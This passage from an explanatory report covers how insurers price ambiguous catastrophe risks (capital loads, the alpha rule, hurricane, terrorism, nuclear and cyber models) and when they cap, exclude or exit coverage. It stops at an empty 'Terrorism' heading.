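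### Doubt that pooling cannot remove

Hogarth and Kunreuther illustrate the problem with two contracts. One expert puts the chance of a loss on each contract at 10 percent, and another puts it at 30 percent. If the chance were definitely 20 percent, the chance of a loss on both would be 0.2 × 0.2, or 4 percent. But if one of the experts is right, the chance of a loss on both is either 1 or 9 percent, which averages 5 percent. The insurer expects 0.4 losses either way, but the variance rises from 0.32 to 0.34 because the two contracts are now more likely to have the same outcome.

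The effect is much larger with 1,000 houses. Suppose they all have the same yearly chance of a $100,000 fire, and this chance is either 0.5 or 2 percent, with equal probability. Given the true chance, they burn independently. The law of total variance splits the variation in claims into two parts:

variance of claims = average variance when the chance is known + variance of the expected number of claims.

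The first part of the variance comes from luck in which houses burn. It is 5.0 if the chance of a fire is 0.5 percent and 19.6 if it is 2 percent, or 12.3 on average. The second part comes from not knowing the chance. The insurer expects either 5 or 20 claims, each 7.5 away from the average of 12.5, so this part is 7.5², or 56.3. The total variance is 68.5, which gives a standard deviation of about 8.3 claims. If the chance were known to be 1.25 percent, the standard deviation would be 3.5 claims.

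More houses reduce the first kind of variation but not the second. This is the standard deviation of the cost per house:

| Number of houses | Chance known to be 1.25% | Chance either 0.5% or 2% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $11,110 | $11,110 |
| 100 | $1,111 | $1,338 |
| 1,000 | $351 | $828 |
| 10,000 | $111 | $758 |
| 1,000,000 | $11 | $750 |

The doubt makes no difference for a single house, which either burns or doesn't, with an overall chance of 1.25 percent in both columns. With a million houses, almost all the remaining variation comes from the doubt. The $750 is the gap between the average expected loss and either expert's prediction, and adding customers does not reduce it. The correlation between losses on any two houses is less than 0.005, yet with 1,000 houses it makes the variance more than five times as large as it would be if the losses were independent.

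After a year of claims on these houses, the insurer could be nearly sure which expert is right, because 5 fires are easy to tell from 20, and it could then change its price. It can't learn this way about a hurricane that comes once in 200 years.

### From variance to price

A profit-seeking company has several reasons to care about less predictable losses. Hogarth and Kunreuther mention the costs of bankruptcy and a tax system that takes more, on average, from a firm whose income varies widely. The survival constraint, which limits an insurer's chance of ruin, leads most directly to a price.

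Suppose the insurer must hold capital Z against its existing policies, and Z′ once it adds a new contract. Its owners could earn a return y on the extra capital elsewhere, so the contract has to bring in an expected profit of at least y(Z′ − Z). That profit is the price p minus the expected loss L, which here includes administrative costs. Competition prevents the insurer from charging more than it needs, so

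p = L + y(Z′ − Z).

The same contract can therefore cost more from one insurer than from another. An insurer that already covers Florida homes must add more capital to back a Florida hurricane policy than an insurer that covers earthquakes in Japan.

For the 1,000 houses, suppose again that the insurer may have at most a 1-in-200 yearly chance of ruin, that capital costs 10 percent, and that the pure premiums help pay the claims. Leaving out expenses, the prices are:

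| What the insurer assumes | Claims it must be able to pay | Owners' capital per house | Price per house |
|---|---|---|---|
| The chance is 1.25% | 22 | $950 | $1,345 |
| The chance is 0.5% or 2%, equally likely | 31 | $1,850 | $1,435 |
| It must meet the limit even if the chance is 2% | 32 | $1,950 | $1,445 |

Doubt about the shared probability adds $90 to the price even if the insurer is neutral toward ambiguity and averages the two experts' views. Preparing for the pessimistic expert to be right adds only another $10. Insuring a million houses lowers the cost of capital from $95 to $3 per house if the probability is known, but only from $185 to $78 if it isn't.

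The total surcharge for 1,000 houses is about 7 percent, well below most of those in the surveys. Capital costs alone therefore probably don't explain what insurers charge for ambiguity on ordinary, well-pooled risks. Capital costs make up a much larger share of the price of catastrophe insurance.

### How much weight to give the worst model

Under the original rule of Walker and Dietz, only the worst model matters, where a "model" is any estimate of the probabilities of different losses. In the version published in 2019, Walker and Dietz let the insurer give some weight to the most favorable model too. It holds the smallest amount Z for which

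α × highest P(losses > Z) + (1 − α) × lowest P(losses > Z) ≤ θ,

where θ is the tolerated chance of ruin, and "highest" and "lowest" refer to the estimates from the different models. The number α, between 0 and 1, expresses the insurer's attitude to ambiguity. At α = 1 only the worst model counts, and at α = 0 only the best. If the models are spread symmetrically around a central one, an insurer with α = 0.5 is neutral, and one with a higher α dislikes ambiguity.

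The expected loss L is an average over all the models, whatever α is. An insurer with α = 1 can therefore charge for the worst model without believing it, so a high premium doesn't necessarily mean a high estimate of the probability.

Dietz and Niehörster (2020), in *Pricing ambiguity in catastrophe risk insurance*, use the same formula but describe it in words as a weighted average of the amounts that the worst and best models require:

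Z = α × Z(worst) + (1 − α) × Z(best).

This rule is simpler and agrees with the other when α is 0 or 1, but the two can differ considerably in between. For the 1,000 houses, the insurer needs funds for 32 claims under the pessimistic expert's estimate and 12 under the optimistic expert's. With α = 0.5, averaging these amounts gives 22 claims, the same as if the chance were known to be 1.25 percent, while averaging the chances of ruin gives 31. A supposedly neutral insurer would therefore charge nothing extra for the doubt if it averaged the amounts, and $90 extra per house if it averaged the chances of ruin.

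Walker and Dietz also average the amounts of capital when they derive explicit prices. In their simplest case, the insurer knows the variance of its losses but has only a range for their mean, and considers every value in the range equally likely. The ambiguity load on a new contract is then

(2α − 1) × y/(1 + y) × √3 × s,

where s is the standard deviation of the possible values of the contract's expected loss. For such a range, √3 × s is half its width. If a house's expected loss could be anything from $500 to $2,000, half the width is $750, and with y at 10 percent the load is $68 at α = 1 and zero at α = 0.5. If values near the middle are more likely, with the probability falling steadily toward both ends, √6 replaces √3, because a triangular distribution must be wider to have the same standard deviation.

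Walker and Dietz write that this load grows with the ambiguity of the insurer's existing business. But they also assume that the models fall in the same order of pessimism for every contract. The terms for the existing business then cancel out, and each new contract adds its ambiguity in full.

The assumption may fail if one model predicts more storms in Florida and another predicts more in Texas. An insurer that covers both states is then less unsure of its total losses than of its losses in either state, so a new contract could reduce its overall ambiguity and justify a discount. Walker and Dietz leave this case out to keep the mathematics manageable.

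### Hurricanes in Florida and Dominica

Dietz and Niehörster applied the rule to hurricane wind damage to about 5 million homes in Florida. They used 15 models of how often hurricanes form, based on different climate models and different methods of estimating storms from climate. A single, simplified loss model turned each into an exceedance curve, so the curves differ only because of the hurricane forecasts. In practice, insurers are also unsure how much damage a given storm will do.

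The imaginary insurer has no other business, so Z is zero before it takes on the contract. It must be able to pay a 1-in-200-year loss, and its capital costs 10 percent. These are the results in billions of dollars, with the capital worked out from the premiums:

| | Expected loss | Capital | Cost of capital | Premium |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| α = 0.5 | 3.8 | 75 | 7.5 | 11.3 |
| α = 1 | 3.8 | 98 | 9.8 | 13.6 |

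Even at α = 0.5, the premium is about three times the expected loss. Most of it pays for capital that the insurer will need only in a very bad year. Using only the worst model's capital requirement adds another $2.3 billion, or 20 percent. The figures are somewhat high because Dietz and Niehörster charge the 10 percent on the 1-in-200-year loss without deducting the premiums that would help pay it. A real insurer would also have other business to pool with the Florida homes.

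If the insurer believed only one model, its premium would be between $8.8 billion and $16.3 billion, depending on the model. The highest premium exceeds the $13.6 billion premium at α = 1, although both are based on the same capital, because the most pessimistic model also predicts higher average losses than the other models.

The $2.3 billion is not necessarily the ambiguity load, because α = 0.5 is guaranteed to be neutral only when the models are symmetric, and these are not. Removing the most pessimistic of the 15 models, an outlier, would lower the premium at α = 0.5 from $11.3 billion to about $10.1 billion. Common industry methods of blending all 15 models into one curve also gave premiums below $11.3 billion.

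A stricter survival constraint raises the premium but makes α slightly less important. Moving from α = 0.5 to α = 1 adds 16 percent when the insurer must be able to pay a 1-in-500-year loss, compared with 20 percent for a 1-in-200-year loss, because the models' estimates happen to agree a little more closely for the rarer loss.

On the Caribbean island of Dominica, the uncertainty was about the buildings instead of the storms. Dietz and Niehörster considered 3,000 low-income homes, using one hurricane model and six sets of assumptions about how well the homes would withstand wind. The expected loss was $184,516 a year, or about $62 per home. At α = 0.5, the premium was $934,322, or about $311 per home, which is five times the expected loss. At α = 1, it was 43 percent higher, or about $444 per home.

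One pessimistic assumption again had a large effect. The premium at α = 0.5 was higher than under five of the six sets of assumptions taken individually, because the sixth, in which the homes had no protection, produced much larger losses. An insurer could remove some of the doubt about protection by inspecting the roofs, but it has no similar way to reduce doubt about how often hurricanes occur.

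### Beliefs, correlation and blame

In 1994, the economists Larry Berger and Howard Kunreuther examined whether ordinary risk aversion could explain ambiguity loads. They used expected utility theory, in which a loss twice as large is more than twice as bad for a risk-averse insurer. According to Dietz and Niehörster's summary, ambiguity raises the price in this theory only if it makes the insurer's risks more correlated, as it does for the 1,000 houses. The price per contract should then rise with the number of identical contracts. There should be no ambiguity load on a single contract, or on many contracts that can only fail together.

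The warranty survey contradicts this prediction. Actuaries charged more for unclear odds even when the computers could only fail together, including when the chance of failure was 1 percent.

This is also hard to explain with a 1-in-200 survival constraint. A firm 1 percent chance that every computer fails already exceeds the tolerated 0.5 percent, so the insurer needs enough money to repair them all. Doubt about the 1 percent can't increase that amount, whatever α is. But the questionnaire didn't specify a limit, and a constraint could explain the answers if the actuaries had a looser one in mind. An insurer that tolerated a 2 percent chance of ruin would need no capital for a firm 1 percent, but might need it if one expert thought the chance was 5 percent.

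Berger and Kunreuther concluded that a survival constraint fits the survey evidence better than expected utility does. However, they derived their ambiguity load from an extreme case, in which the loss has a 90 percent chance of being impossible and a 10 percent chance of being certain.

The psychologists Hillel Einhorn and Robin Hogarth instead put the adjustment in people's beliefs. In the model they published in 1985, a person starts from a best estimate p, imagines higher and lower values, and ends up with

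p + d(1 − p − p^b),

where d is the amount of doubt and b governs how much weight the person gives to lower values compared with higher ones. When b is 1, both count equally, but there is more room above a small probability than below it, so doubt raises the estimate. With d at 0.01, an estimate of 1 percent becomes 1.98 percent, which nearly doubles the expected loss. An estimate of 40 percent becomes 40.2 percent, and one of 60 percent falls to 59.8 percent.

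This model predicts a load even on a single contract and without any capital requirement. It also predicts that the load will be proportionately largest for rare losses and fade as the loss becomes more likely, and that people pricing as insurers will dislike ambiguity more than people pricing as consumers. The experiments in *Risk, Ambiguity, and Insurance* (Hogarth and Kunreuther, 1989) fit both predictions. But the model has two adjustable numbers, which make it easier to fit to results. The model also doesn't explain why competitors with more accurate beliefs wouldn't undercut a company that overestimates its losses.

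Fear of blame is another possible reason. Actuaries have to justify their recommendations to underwriters, and Hogarth and Kunreuther cite experiments in which people avoided ambiguous options because the alternatives were easier to defend. Managers may also be more cautious than shareholders would like if they receive a share of the profits but suffer a large penalty when the company fails.

If blame is the cause, loads should be smaller when nobody will review the decision. The actuaries in the warranty survey answered anonymously and still charged more for unclear odds, which is weak evidence against this explanation. They may have been following habits learned in jobs where they had to defend their prices, though.

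Competition can also give a neutral insurer a reason to charge extra. If several companies estimate the same risk independently, the one with the lowest estimate tends to offer the lowest price and win the customer. Its estimate is then more likely to be too low than too high, which is called the winner's curse. Hogarth and Kunreuther credit Jeryl Mumpower with applying this idea to ambiguous insurance risks. The winner's curse predicts a larger load when companies' estimates vary more, and no load when all companies use the same estimate. It can't directly explain the warranty prices, because the actuaries were advising a manufacturer and were not bidding against rivals.

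More than one of these explanations can be true at once. An actuary may overestimate a probability, add a margin that is easy to defend, and pass the price to an underwriter who adds the cost of capital. The surveys recorded each person's final price but usually not the reasons for it.

### Choosing α and the models

An insurer using the α rule has to choose a value for α with little to guide it. Dietz and Niehörster know of no direct evidence on the values that insurers' prices imply. They suggest that an insurer calculate its premiums for several values of α and decide which ones it finds reasonable. They propose a range of 0.5 to 1 for a cautious insurer. Comparing premiums this way makes the choice of α explicit, but it could let the insurer pick a price and then find the α that justifies it.

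Competition may limit an insurer's choice of α. In *Agent-based Modeling and Simulation of Ambiguity in Catastrophe Insurance Markets*, Bi, Zhao and colleagues (2025) simulated a market in which each insurer chooses α as part of its business strategy. Brokers buy from the cheapest insurer, and the simulation searches for an outcome in which no insurer gains by changing its α. When the insurers differed in size, the small ones chose less cautious values to compete with the large ones. In a version based on Lloyd's, where a lead insurer sets the terms and others take shares of the risk, insurers chose more cautious values and fewer went bankrupt. These results depend on the simulation's assumptions about how insurers and customers behave, but they suggest that α may reflect an insurer's position in the market as well as its attitude to ambiguity.

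Walker and Dietz also leave open whether following such a rule is rational for a company. They note that the usual justifications for rules of this kind concern an individual or a social planner.

The choice of models can matter more than α. If a third expert put the chance of a fire at 5 percent, the insurer of 1,000 houses would need funds for almost 70 claims at α = 1, instead of 32. The rule ignores how plausible each model is, so the insurer would need the same amount however little it trusted the third expert. Dietz and Niehörster found that leaving out any one Florida model made little difference to the premium unless that model was the most or least pessimistic.

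An insurer that includes every model that might be right can end up, under a cautious rule, with a price that nobody will pay, but if it includes only a few, it may leave out the one that matters. The philosopher Richard Bradley argues in *Catastrophe insurance decision making when the science is uncertain* (2024) that theories of ambiguity have neglected this problem. One assessment of Florida's hurricane modeling that he cites used 972 models, while a leading modeling firm bases its preferred forecast on 13.

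Bradley proposes that scientists arrange the models in nested sets. The smallest set contains the best-supported models, and each larger set adds less well supported ones, so the insurer can be more confident that it includes the truth. The insurer chooses how much confidence it needs, which can depend on how much it stands to lose. It then takes the smallest set that provides this confidence and holds enough capital to meet its survival constraint under every model in the set. An implausible model would count only when the stakes were high enough to justify a larger set. But the insurer still has to decide how much confidence a given loss requires, and scientists have to rank models that may be hard to tell apart using data on past storms.

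He also uses the idea to show why reinsurance can be worthwhile even when both companies have the same evidence. In his example, an insurer that considers three exceedance curves needs about $7 million of extra capital to reduce its chance of ruin from 5 percent to 0.2 percent. A reinsurer that is neutral toward ambiguity and uses only one of the curves needs about $5 million to cover the same losses. If capital costs 10 percent a year, passing the risk to the reinsurer saves $200,000 a year, which the two can share. The saving is real only if the reinsurer's curve is good enough, because if the true losses are closer to the worst curve, the reinsurer has set aside too little.

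Even a large set of models may leave out something important. If an insurer suspects that losses could exceed those in its worst model, Dietz and Niehörster accept that it may still need to apply an arbitrary multiplier to the premium, much as the actuaries in the warranty survey did.

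## How do underwriters put numbers on events with little or no loss history?

Until 1992, most insurers in Florida estimated hurricane losses from past claims, adjusted for recent trends. Those claims came mainly from two quiet decades. An average of 1.5 intense hurricanes a year formed in the Atlantic between 1971 and 1991, compared with 2.2 a year over the whole period from 1944. Population density along the southeast Atlantic coast also rose by 75 percent between 1970 and 1990 (Churney and Ma, 2012), so a storm could destroy much more property than the old claims implied.

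Hurricane Andrew hit south Florida in August 1992, cost insurers $15.5 billion and helped to bankrupt 11 of them. Karen Clark, who had founded the modeling company AIR five years earlier, later told Business Insurance that people had thought the worst case was about $7 billion. The first hurricane model put it as high as $60 billion, but few insurers believed that. Three months after the storm, *Hurricane Andrew's Message to Insurers* (Clark, 1992) argued that Andrew was not even a rare event. A storm of similar strength had struck New England in 1938, and Clark thought a repeat could cost well over $20 billion.

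AIR had estimated within hours of Andrew's landfall that insured losses could reach $13 billion, which was close to the final figure. By then the storm's path was known, so this tested AIR's damage estimates but not its estimates of how often such storms occur. Insurers widely adopted catastrophe models in the following years. The hurricanes of 2004 and 2005 cost them over $80 billion, yet only three very small Florida companies failed. Better models probably helped, as did higher premiums and a new state reinsurance fund.

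### From a simulated storm to a loss

Most catastrophe models have the three parts that Heitfield describes. The hazard module lists possible storms, each with a path, strength and yearly probability, and calculates the wind speed at each insured building. The vulnerability module converts wind speed into damage. The financial module applies deductibles, limits and reinsurance to work out what the insurer pays.

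Suppose one storm in the catalogue has a yearly chance of 1 in 1,000 and would bring winds of 130 miles per hour to a $300,000 house. If the vulnerability module estimates the damage at 20 percent of the house's value, repairs cost $60,000. The insurer pays $54,000 after a $6,000 deductible, so this storm adds 0.001 × $54,000 = $54 to the house's yearly expected loss. The model repeats the calculation for every storm and every house. To produce an exceedance curve, it simulates many years and ranks them by total loss. In a run of 10,000 years, the 1-in-250-year loss is about the 40th largest.

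Modelers have to use judgment at every step. In Florida, some give less weight to old storms because the climate has changed. The modeling firms also use different engineering models for local winds, and they estimate damage from different mixes of claims data, engineering studies and expert opinion. If these choices led a modeler to put the damage to the house at 30 percent instead of 20, the insurer's estimated payment would rise by more than half, to $84,000.

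Mao (2014), in *Catastrophe Model Blending*, compared three leading models' estimates of the 1-in-250-year hurricane loss in Florida. The low and high figures are the ends of each model's 95 percent uncertainty interval, in billions of dollars:

| Model | Low | Mean | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIR | 90 | 94 | 100 |
| EQECAT | 54 | 100 | 151 |
| RMS | 65 | 86 | 110 |

The companies disagreed much more about how uncertain the loss was than about its mean. Their three means are within $14 billion of each other, but EQECAT's interval, which sets both ends of the full range from $54 billion to $151 billion, is almost ten times as wide as AIR's. An insurer that used only AIR's model could have concluded that there was little ambiguity to charge for. Similar statewide totals can also hide the disagreement about individual ZIP codes that Heitfield measured.

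### Asking experts how often hurricanes will strike

After Hurricane Katrina in 2005, the modeling company RMS decided that the long-term record was no longer a good guide to the next five years. The journalist St. John (2010) describes what it did instead in *Florida insurers rely on dubious storm model*, which is quoted at length in *82 Billion Prediction* (Pielke, 2010). RMS asked four scientists, meeting in a Bermuda hotel room, how many hurricanes would form from 2006 to 2010, how many would reach land, how many would reach the Caribbean, and how long the trend would last. They gave four different estimates, all above the historical average, and RMS took the mean. This raised the expected number of major hurricanes hitting the United States from 0.63 to 0.90 a year. By St. John's account, the change opened an $82 billion gap between the money insurers had and the money they needed.

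All four scientists already believed that hurricane activity was rising, a view many of their colleagues disputed. One of them, Jim Elsner, said he had expected a general discussion and was uncomfortable when he realized that RMS wanted numbers for its pricing model. RMS assigned most of the increase to Florida, although Elsner's research suggested that the storms would shift north toward the Carolinas. He had wanted to discuss where the storms would go, but he said the facilitator told him there wasn't time.

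RMS later used larger panels. In October 2006 it showed seven scientists a range of statistical models, and Claims Journal (2006) reported that the scientists supported a forecast very similar to the first. Roger Pielke, who took part in the 2008 panel, wrote that monkeys would have arrived at the same results. A panel that can only choose weights for a given list of models can't produce an average outside the range of that list, so whoever chooses the models determines much of the result. RMS replied that the forecast came from independent experts and that it updated the underlying models every year. Insurance Journal's *RMS Withdraws Five-Year Hurricane Model from Florida* (2007) reported that Florida's reviewers questioned how RMS had chosen the scientists and could not confirm that its elicitation method was acceptable.

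The forecasts for 2006 to 2010 turned out much too high. AIR and EQECAT had also introduced short-term models, and PropertyCasualty360 (2011) reported Clark's comparison of all three with actual losses. The models implied insured losses of $60.4 billion to $68.2 billion over the five years, but the total was $15.2 billion. Clark's benchmark, the long-term average of about $10 billion a year, implied $50 billion, which was also more than three times too high.

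The modelers answered that five years is too short for a test, and the figures support them. An EQECAT executive told PropertyCasualty360 (2011) that losses averaged about $3 billion a year counting from 2006 but about $15 billion counting from 2004. Landfall counts provide only a slightly better test. Clark (2009) recorded four hurricane landfalls in the United States from 2006 to 2008. She calculated that RMS's forecast implied about 2.4 a year, compared with a long-term average of 1.7. If landfalls occur at random, the chance of exactly four in three years is about 17 percent at the long-term rate and 8 percent at RMS's rate, so those three years favor the long-term rate by only two to one.

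### Weighing judgment against a short record

Actuaries combine a prior estimate with a short record by credibility weighting. The usual formula is

estimate = Z × observed rate + (1 − Z) × prior rate, with Z = n/(n + k),

where n is the number of years of data and k is the number of years of data that the prior estimate is worth.

Suppose experts put the yearly rate of a major cloud outage at 5 percent on average, and an insurer has seen one outage in ten years, a rate of 10 percent. If the experts' estimate counts as much as 40 years of data, the insurer's own record gets a weight of 10/(10 + 40), or 0.2, and the new estimate is 0.2 × 10% + 0.8 × 5% = 6%. With no outages in those ten years, the new estimate would have been 4 percent.

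The value of k depends on how uncertain the prior is. For rare events that occur at random, k is the prior rate divided by the variance of the possible rates. If the experts' figures have a standard deviation of 3.5 percentage points, k is about 0.05/0.035², or 40. If the standard deviation is only 1 point, k is 500, and one outage in ten years raises the estimate only to 5.1 percent.

When experts agree closely, their estimate can therefore be very hard to correct, even if they are all wrong for the same reason. The scientists in Bermuda shared a view of hurricane trends before they met, so the differences between their answers probably understated the uncertainty. An insurer can allow for this by setting k lower than the spread of the answers suggests.

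### Terrorist attacks

Before September 11, 2001, US insurers usually covered terrorism under ordinary commercial policies at no extra charge (Trout 2025, *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*). This was silent coverage, in which a policy neither names nor excludes a risk and nobody has priced it. The attacks cost insurers $32.5 billion.

Modelers then adapted the hurricane method. They replaced the storms with a catalogue of attacks, such as a truck bomb of a certain size at a certain building, and the wind calculations with models of blast damage. But they had no equivalent of 150 years of storm records, so they asked experts how often attacks would happen. AIR Worldwide (2016) used a panel of counterterrorism specialists who had worked at the FBI, the CIA and other government agencies. The panel followed the Delphi method, in which experts typically give estimates separately, see a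 summary of the group's answers, and revise their own over several rounds. They studied the steps in a successful terrorist operation and estimated the frequency and severity of attacks, and AIR used these estimates to build its catalogue.

*Assessing the Nature and Role of Terrorism Risk Models* (Mitchell and Silke, 2023) compares the three main models using the companies' technical documents. AIR's and RMS's models leave out bombs smaller than about 200 kilograms because these are unlikely to cause catastrophic property damage. Only the third model, Sunstone, includes shootings and truck attacks, which have been common in Western countries in recent years. Mitchell and Silke describe Sunstone's approach to probabilities as simplistic and somewhat arbitrary. They also find that all three models still work largely as they did when introduced.

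RMS lowered its estimates of the probability of large terrorist attacks in Canada, Denmark, Ireland, Italy and the UK after it analyzed a decade of attacks and plots (*Managing the Changing Landscape of Terrorism Risk*, 2014). Plots are useful evidence because they are more common than successful attacks. But a drop in known plots could mean that fewer people are planning attacks or that they are hiding their plans better, so someone still has to interpret the numbers.

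An RMS expert told PropertyCasualty360 (2013) that insurers could model terrorism and were covering it profitably. Profit is weak evidence that the price is right, because an insurer makes money on terrorism in any year without a major attack. RMS also said that large, successful attacks might happen once a generation or less. No attack on the scale of September 11 has struck the United States in the 25 years since. The chance of going 25 years without one is about 36 percent if the yearly risk is 1 in 25, and 78 percent if it is 1 in 100. An insurer can hardly tell from this record which rate is right, even though expected losses are four times as high at the first rate as at the second.

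### Nuclear accidents

Serious nuclear accidents are too rare to give a reliable rate, but pumps, valves and generators fail often enough to leave a record. Probabilistic risk assessment estimates the chance of an accident from these smaller failures. Analysts list events that could start an accident, such as a broken cooling pipe, and then trace the chain of safety failures that would damage the reactor core. Suppose a pipe breaks once in 1,000 years, the emergency cooling fails 1 time in 100, and the backup fails 1 time in 10. Multiplying these gives a yearly chance of 1 in a million for that chain. The analysts then add up the chances for all the chains they have identified.

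Underwriters need judgment where records are poor, for example on how often operators make mistakes, and to decide whether failures are independent. If whatever disables the emergency cooling also disables the backup, the chance in this example rises to 1 in 100,000. The total also leaves out any chain of failures that nobody thought of.

The US government's Rasmussen Report of 1975 estimated that core damage would happen once in 20,000 reactor-years (one reactor-year is one reactor operating for one year). Trout cites a 1981 study that used premiums to infer that insurers were assuming a rate of about once in 400 reactor-years, 50 times the government's estimate. He reports that a 1992 review of accident data found the insurers' figure more accurate.

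This is less impressive than it sounds. The 1981 study appeared two years after the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island, so insurers may already have raised their prices in response to an accident that happened after the Rasmussen analysis. Premiums also include loads, so insurers may have believed the risk was lower than their prices implied. And 1 in 400 looks much too high for the decades since. With around 100 US reactors, that rate would mean a damaged core about every four years, but the US has had none since Three Mile Island. Better safety may explain part of the gap.

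American Nuclear Insurers, the pool that covers US reactors, inspects each plant and adjusts that plant's premium based on what it finds. Trout reports that these adjustments correlate with the safety regulator's findings. The pool may therefore be good at telling which plants are riskier, even if nobody can check its estimate of the average risk.

### Cyberattacks and pandemics

Cyber models simulate failures of technology that many customers share. The Federal Insurance Office's *Report on the Effectiveness of the Terrorism Risk Insurance Program* (2026) includes scenarios for ransomware attacks on an email provider and on an operating system, and for the mass cancellation of the digital certificates that computers use to identify each other. For such events, modelers have to estimate how many insured firms depend on the product, how long it will be unavailable, and what the interruption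 will cost. Insurers can collect data on which products their customers use, but estimates of the event's probability and the outage's length depend much more on expert judgment.

Trout lists estimates of catastrophic cyber losses in the United States that range from $23.8 billion to $1.1 trillion. Much of the difference arises because the lowest estimate covers insured losses in selected scenarios, while the highest covers all economic losses over five years. A 2023 estimate puts the 1-in-250-year insured loss at $30 billion.

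Trout, who works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, concludes that insurers price catastrophic cyber risk fairly well. In 2017, the malware attack NotPetya caused $3 billion of insured losses, yet that year's claims used up only 32.4 percent of US cyber premiums. But part of the loss fell on other policies, including the property insurance under which the drug company Merck claimed $1.4 billion. NotPetya was also only a tenth as large as the estimated 1-in-250-year event, so it is weak evidence of whether insurers have priced the worst events correctly.

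Cyber claims rose sharply in 2020 and 2021. Trout attributes the rise to the Covid-19 pandemic, when many people began working from home with poor security, and counts it as a failure to foresee the effects of a pandemic rather than a failure to price cyber risk. That makes insurers' record on cyber risk look better, but the claims were still made on cyber policies.

Life insurers had prepared for a pandemic. They estimate extra deaths from data on past epidemics and models of how infections spread, but must judge how well an outbreak like the 1918 influenza represents a future one. Trout reports that they came through Covid-19 fairly well. It helped that most who died were old, since older people tend to have less life insurance. Insurers that cover businesses for lost income did much worse because they had not foreseen long lockdowns. Many thought their policies excluded pandemics, but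 courts disagreed.

Trout argues that insurers can price risks they recognize, even when the probability is uncertain, but fail when they have not considered a risk. This distinction is easier to draw afterward. The business insurers knew about pandemics and in many cases had tried to exclude them, but they missed one way a pandemic could lead to claims.

### Costing a disaster without its probability

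An insurer can limit its losses from a disaster without knowing how likely it is. From the late 1800s, fire insurers marked the buildings they covered with pins on a map, so that a single fire would not destroy too many of them. Terrorism models now do something similar by searching for small areas that contain a lot of insured property. These areas are often circles with a radius of 250 meters, about the area that one large bomb could affect. Mitchell and Silke found that RMS's grid of circles could miss part of a cluster of buildings because the circles did not overlap.

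Underwriters also use the probable maximum loss, which traditionally meant the largest loss they thought a property could reasonably suffer. Modelers now usually define it as a point on the exceedance curve, such as the 1-in-250-year loss, so it depends on a probability. But some people still use the term in its older, vaguer sense. For example, Trout's list of cyber estimates includes a 2014 estimate that puts the probable maximum loss at £20 billion, with no stated probability.

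Clark objects to managing a company by a single figure of this kind, because it changes whenever the model does. One RMS update doubled the 1-in-100-year hurricane loss in some regions, according to Colodny Fass' *Hurricane Model Shows Interior Risk is Rising*. An insurer that had canceled policies to meet a target could find it had canceled the wrong ones. She suggests that insurers also calculate their losses from a set of events that stays the same from year to year.

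For decades, Lloyd's has specified disaster scenarios in detail and had each underwriting firm calculate what it would have to pay. Because all the firms consider the same event, Lloyd's can estimate the whole market's loss. But a short list of scenarios can give insurers false confidence. Some companies tested their hurricane losses this way in the 1980s, and Churney and Ma say it left them unaware of other storms that could have cost as much or more.

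The US Treasury runs a larger exercise, described by Carpenter, Douplitzky-Lunati and Purohit (2026), as part of a program that shares terrorism losses with insurers. Each year, officials write a detailed attack scenario and ask insurers to estimate the losses. Participation has been compulsory since 2017 for all but small insurers, and at least 90 percent of the relevant companies respond. In the 2026 scenario, terrorists crash a hijacked cargo plane full of fuel into data centers in Virginia and use malware to attack a large cloud provider at about the same time. The Treasury specifies the coordinates of the crash, the types of buildings affected, and how quickly the cloud service recovers. Insurers then work out how much they and the government would each pay.

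The exercise draws on information that outside experts don't have, because each insurer knows what it covers and on what terms. Carpenter and colleagues also argue that underwriting discipline would reduce the attention paid to the least plausible catastrophes. But officials choose the attack and insurers estimate only its cost, which doesn't show whether the attack is plausible. In one modeled attack on nuclear power plants, losses exceeded $240 billion. The expected loss from such an attack would be about $240 million a year if its yearly chance were 1 in 1,000, but about $2.4 million if it were 1 in 100,000.

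## When do insurers withdraw, and what does the state take on?

A higher premium doesn't limit what an insurer may have to pay. Gen Re's imaginary cyber insurer collects $150 million a year and could face $8 billion of claims if someone corrupted the coding assistant that 4,000 of its customers use. Even at ten times the price, a year's premiums would cover less than a fifth of that. At some point the insurer has to promise less. These are the usual steps, from the mildest to the most drastic:

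| Step | What changes for the customer | Problem it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Higher price | The same cover costs more | The true probability may be above the best estimate, and capital is expensive |
| Lower limit | The policy pays less for any loss | A single claim could be too large |
| Sub-limit or cap | The policy pays less for losses from a named cause | One event could trigger many claims |
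| Exclusion | The policy pays nothing for a named cause | The insurer can't price the cause, or can't afford it even with a small limit |
| Exit | The insurer stops selling the policy | The law forbids an exclusion, or the remaining business isn't worth the risk |

Gen Re works out what a sub-limit would do in its example. If each policy pays at most $100,000 for losses that come from a shared software supplier, the attack on the coding assistant costs the insurer 4,000 × $100,000 = $400 million. The general formula for the worst such event, as a multiple of yearly premiums, is

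largest number of customers sharing one supplier × sub-limit ÷ yearly premiums.

The formula gives about 267 percent here, which leaves some room for ordinary claims below the 300 percent cap that many reinsurers set. It doesn't require a probability, but the insurer does have to know which customers depend on which supplier. Even if the insurer overlooks one, the sub-limit caps the loss from a single event at 10,000 × $100,000 = $1 billion.

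The customers still bear the rest of the damage, which would total $7.6 billion if the attack cost each of the 4,000 firms $2 million. The insurer's protection also depends on how a court reads the contract, which mattered a great deal for cyberattacks and pandemics.

### Nuclear power

Insurers excluded nuclear accidents from ordinary policies in the early years of commercial nuclear power. A family living next to an American reactor can't claim on its home insurance for radioactive contamination. One accident could contaminate thousands of insured buildings, and in the 1950s nobody had a record for estimating how often that would happen.

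Trout recounts that electric utilities were reluctant to build reactors without affordable insurance, so Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act in 1957. The Act required operators to carry liability insurance, specified who would be liable for an accident, and provided government money for losses above the insured amount. Insurers pooled their capacity in what is now American Nuclear Insurers. At first, the pool offered $60 million in coverage per accident, and the government offered up to $500 million more.

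*Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) describes three layers in the present arrangement for nuclear accidents. Insurers pay roughly the first $500 million, the nuclear industry collectively pays about the next $13 billion, and the government covers the rest. Operators contribute to the second layer only after an accident, and all of them contribute, whichever company had it. With around 95 reactors in the country, the $13 billion comes to almost $140 million per reactor.

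The Act sets no amount for the government's layer. It limits the industry's liability to the first two layers, and if the damage exceeds them, Congress must consider how to compensate the victims. The victims therefore carry some risk that Congress will pay less than they lost.

No accident has come close to testing this. Insurers paid about $71 million after Three Mile Island, well within the first layer. Trout reports that the pool now passes less of its risk to reinsurers, which he takes as a sign of growing confidence. Yet after almost seventy years of experience, the most it will cover for one reactor is not much higher than it was in 1957, adjusted for inflation.

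### Terrorism

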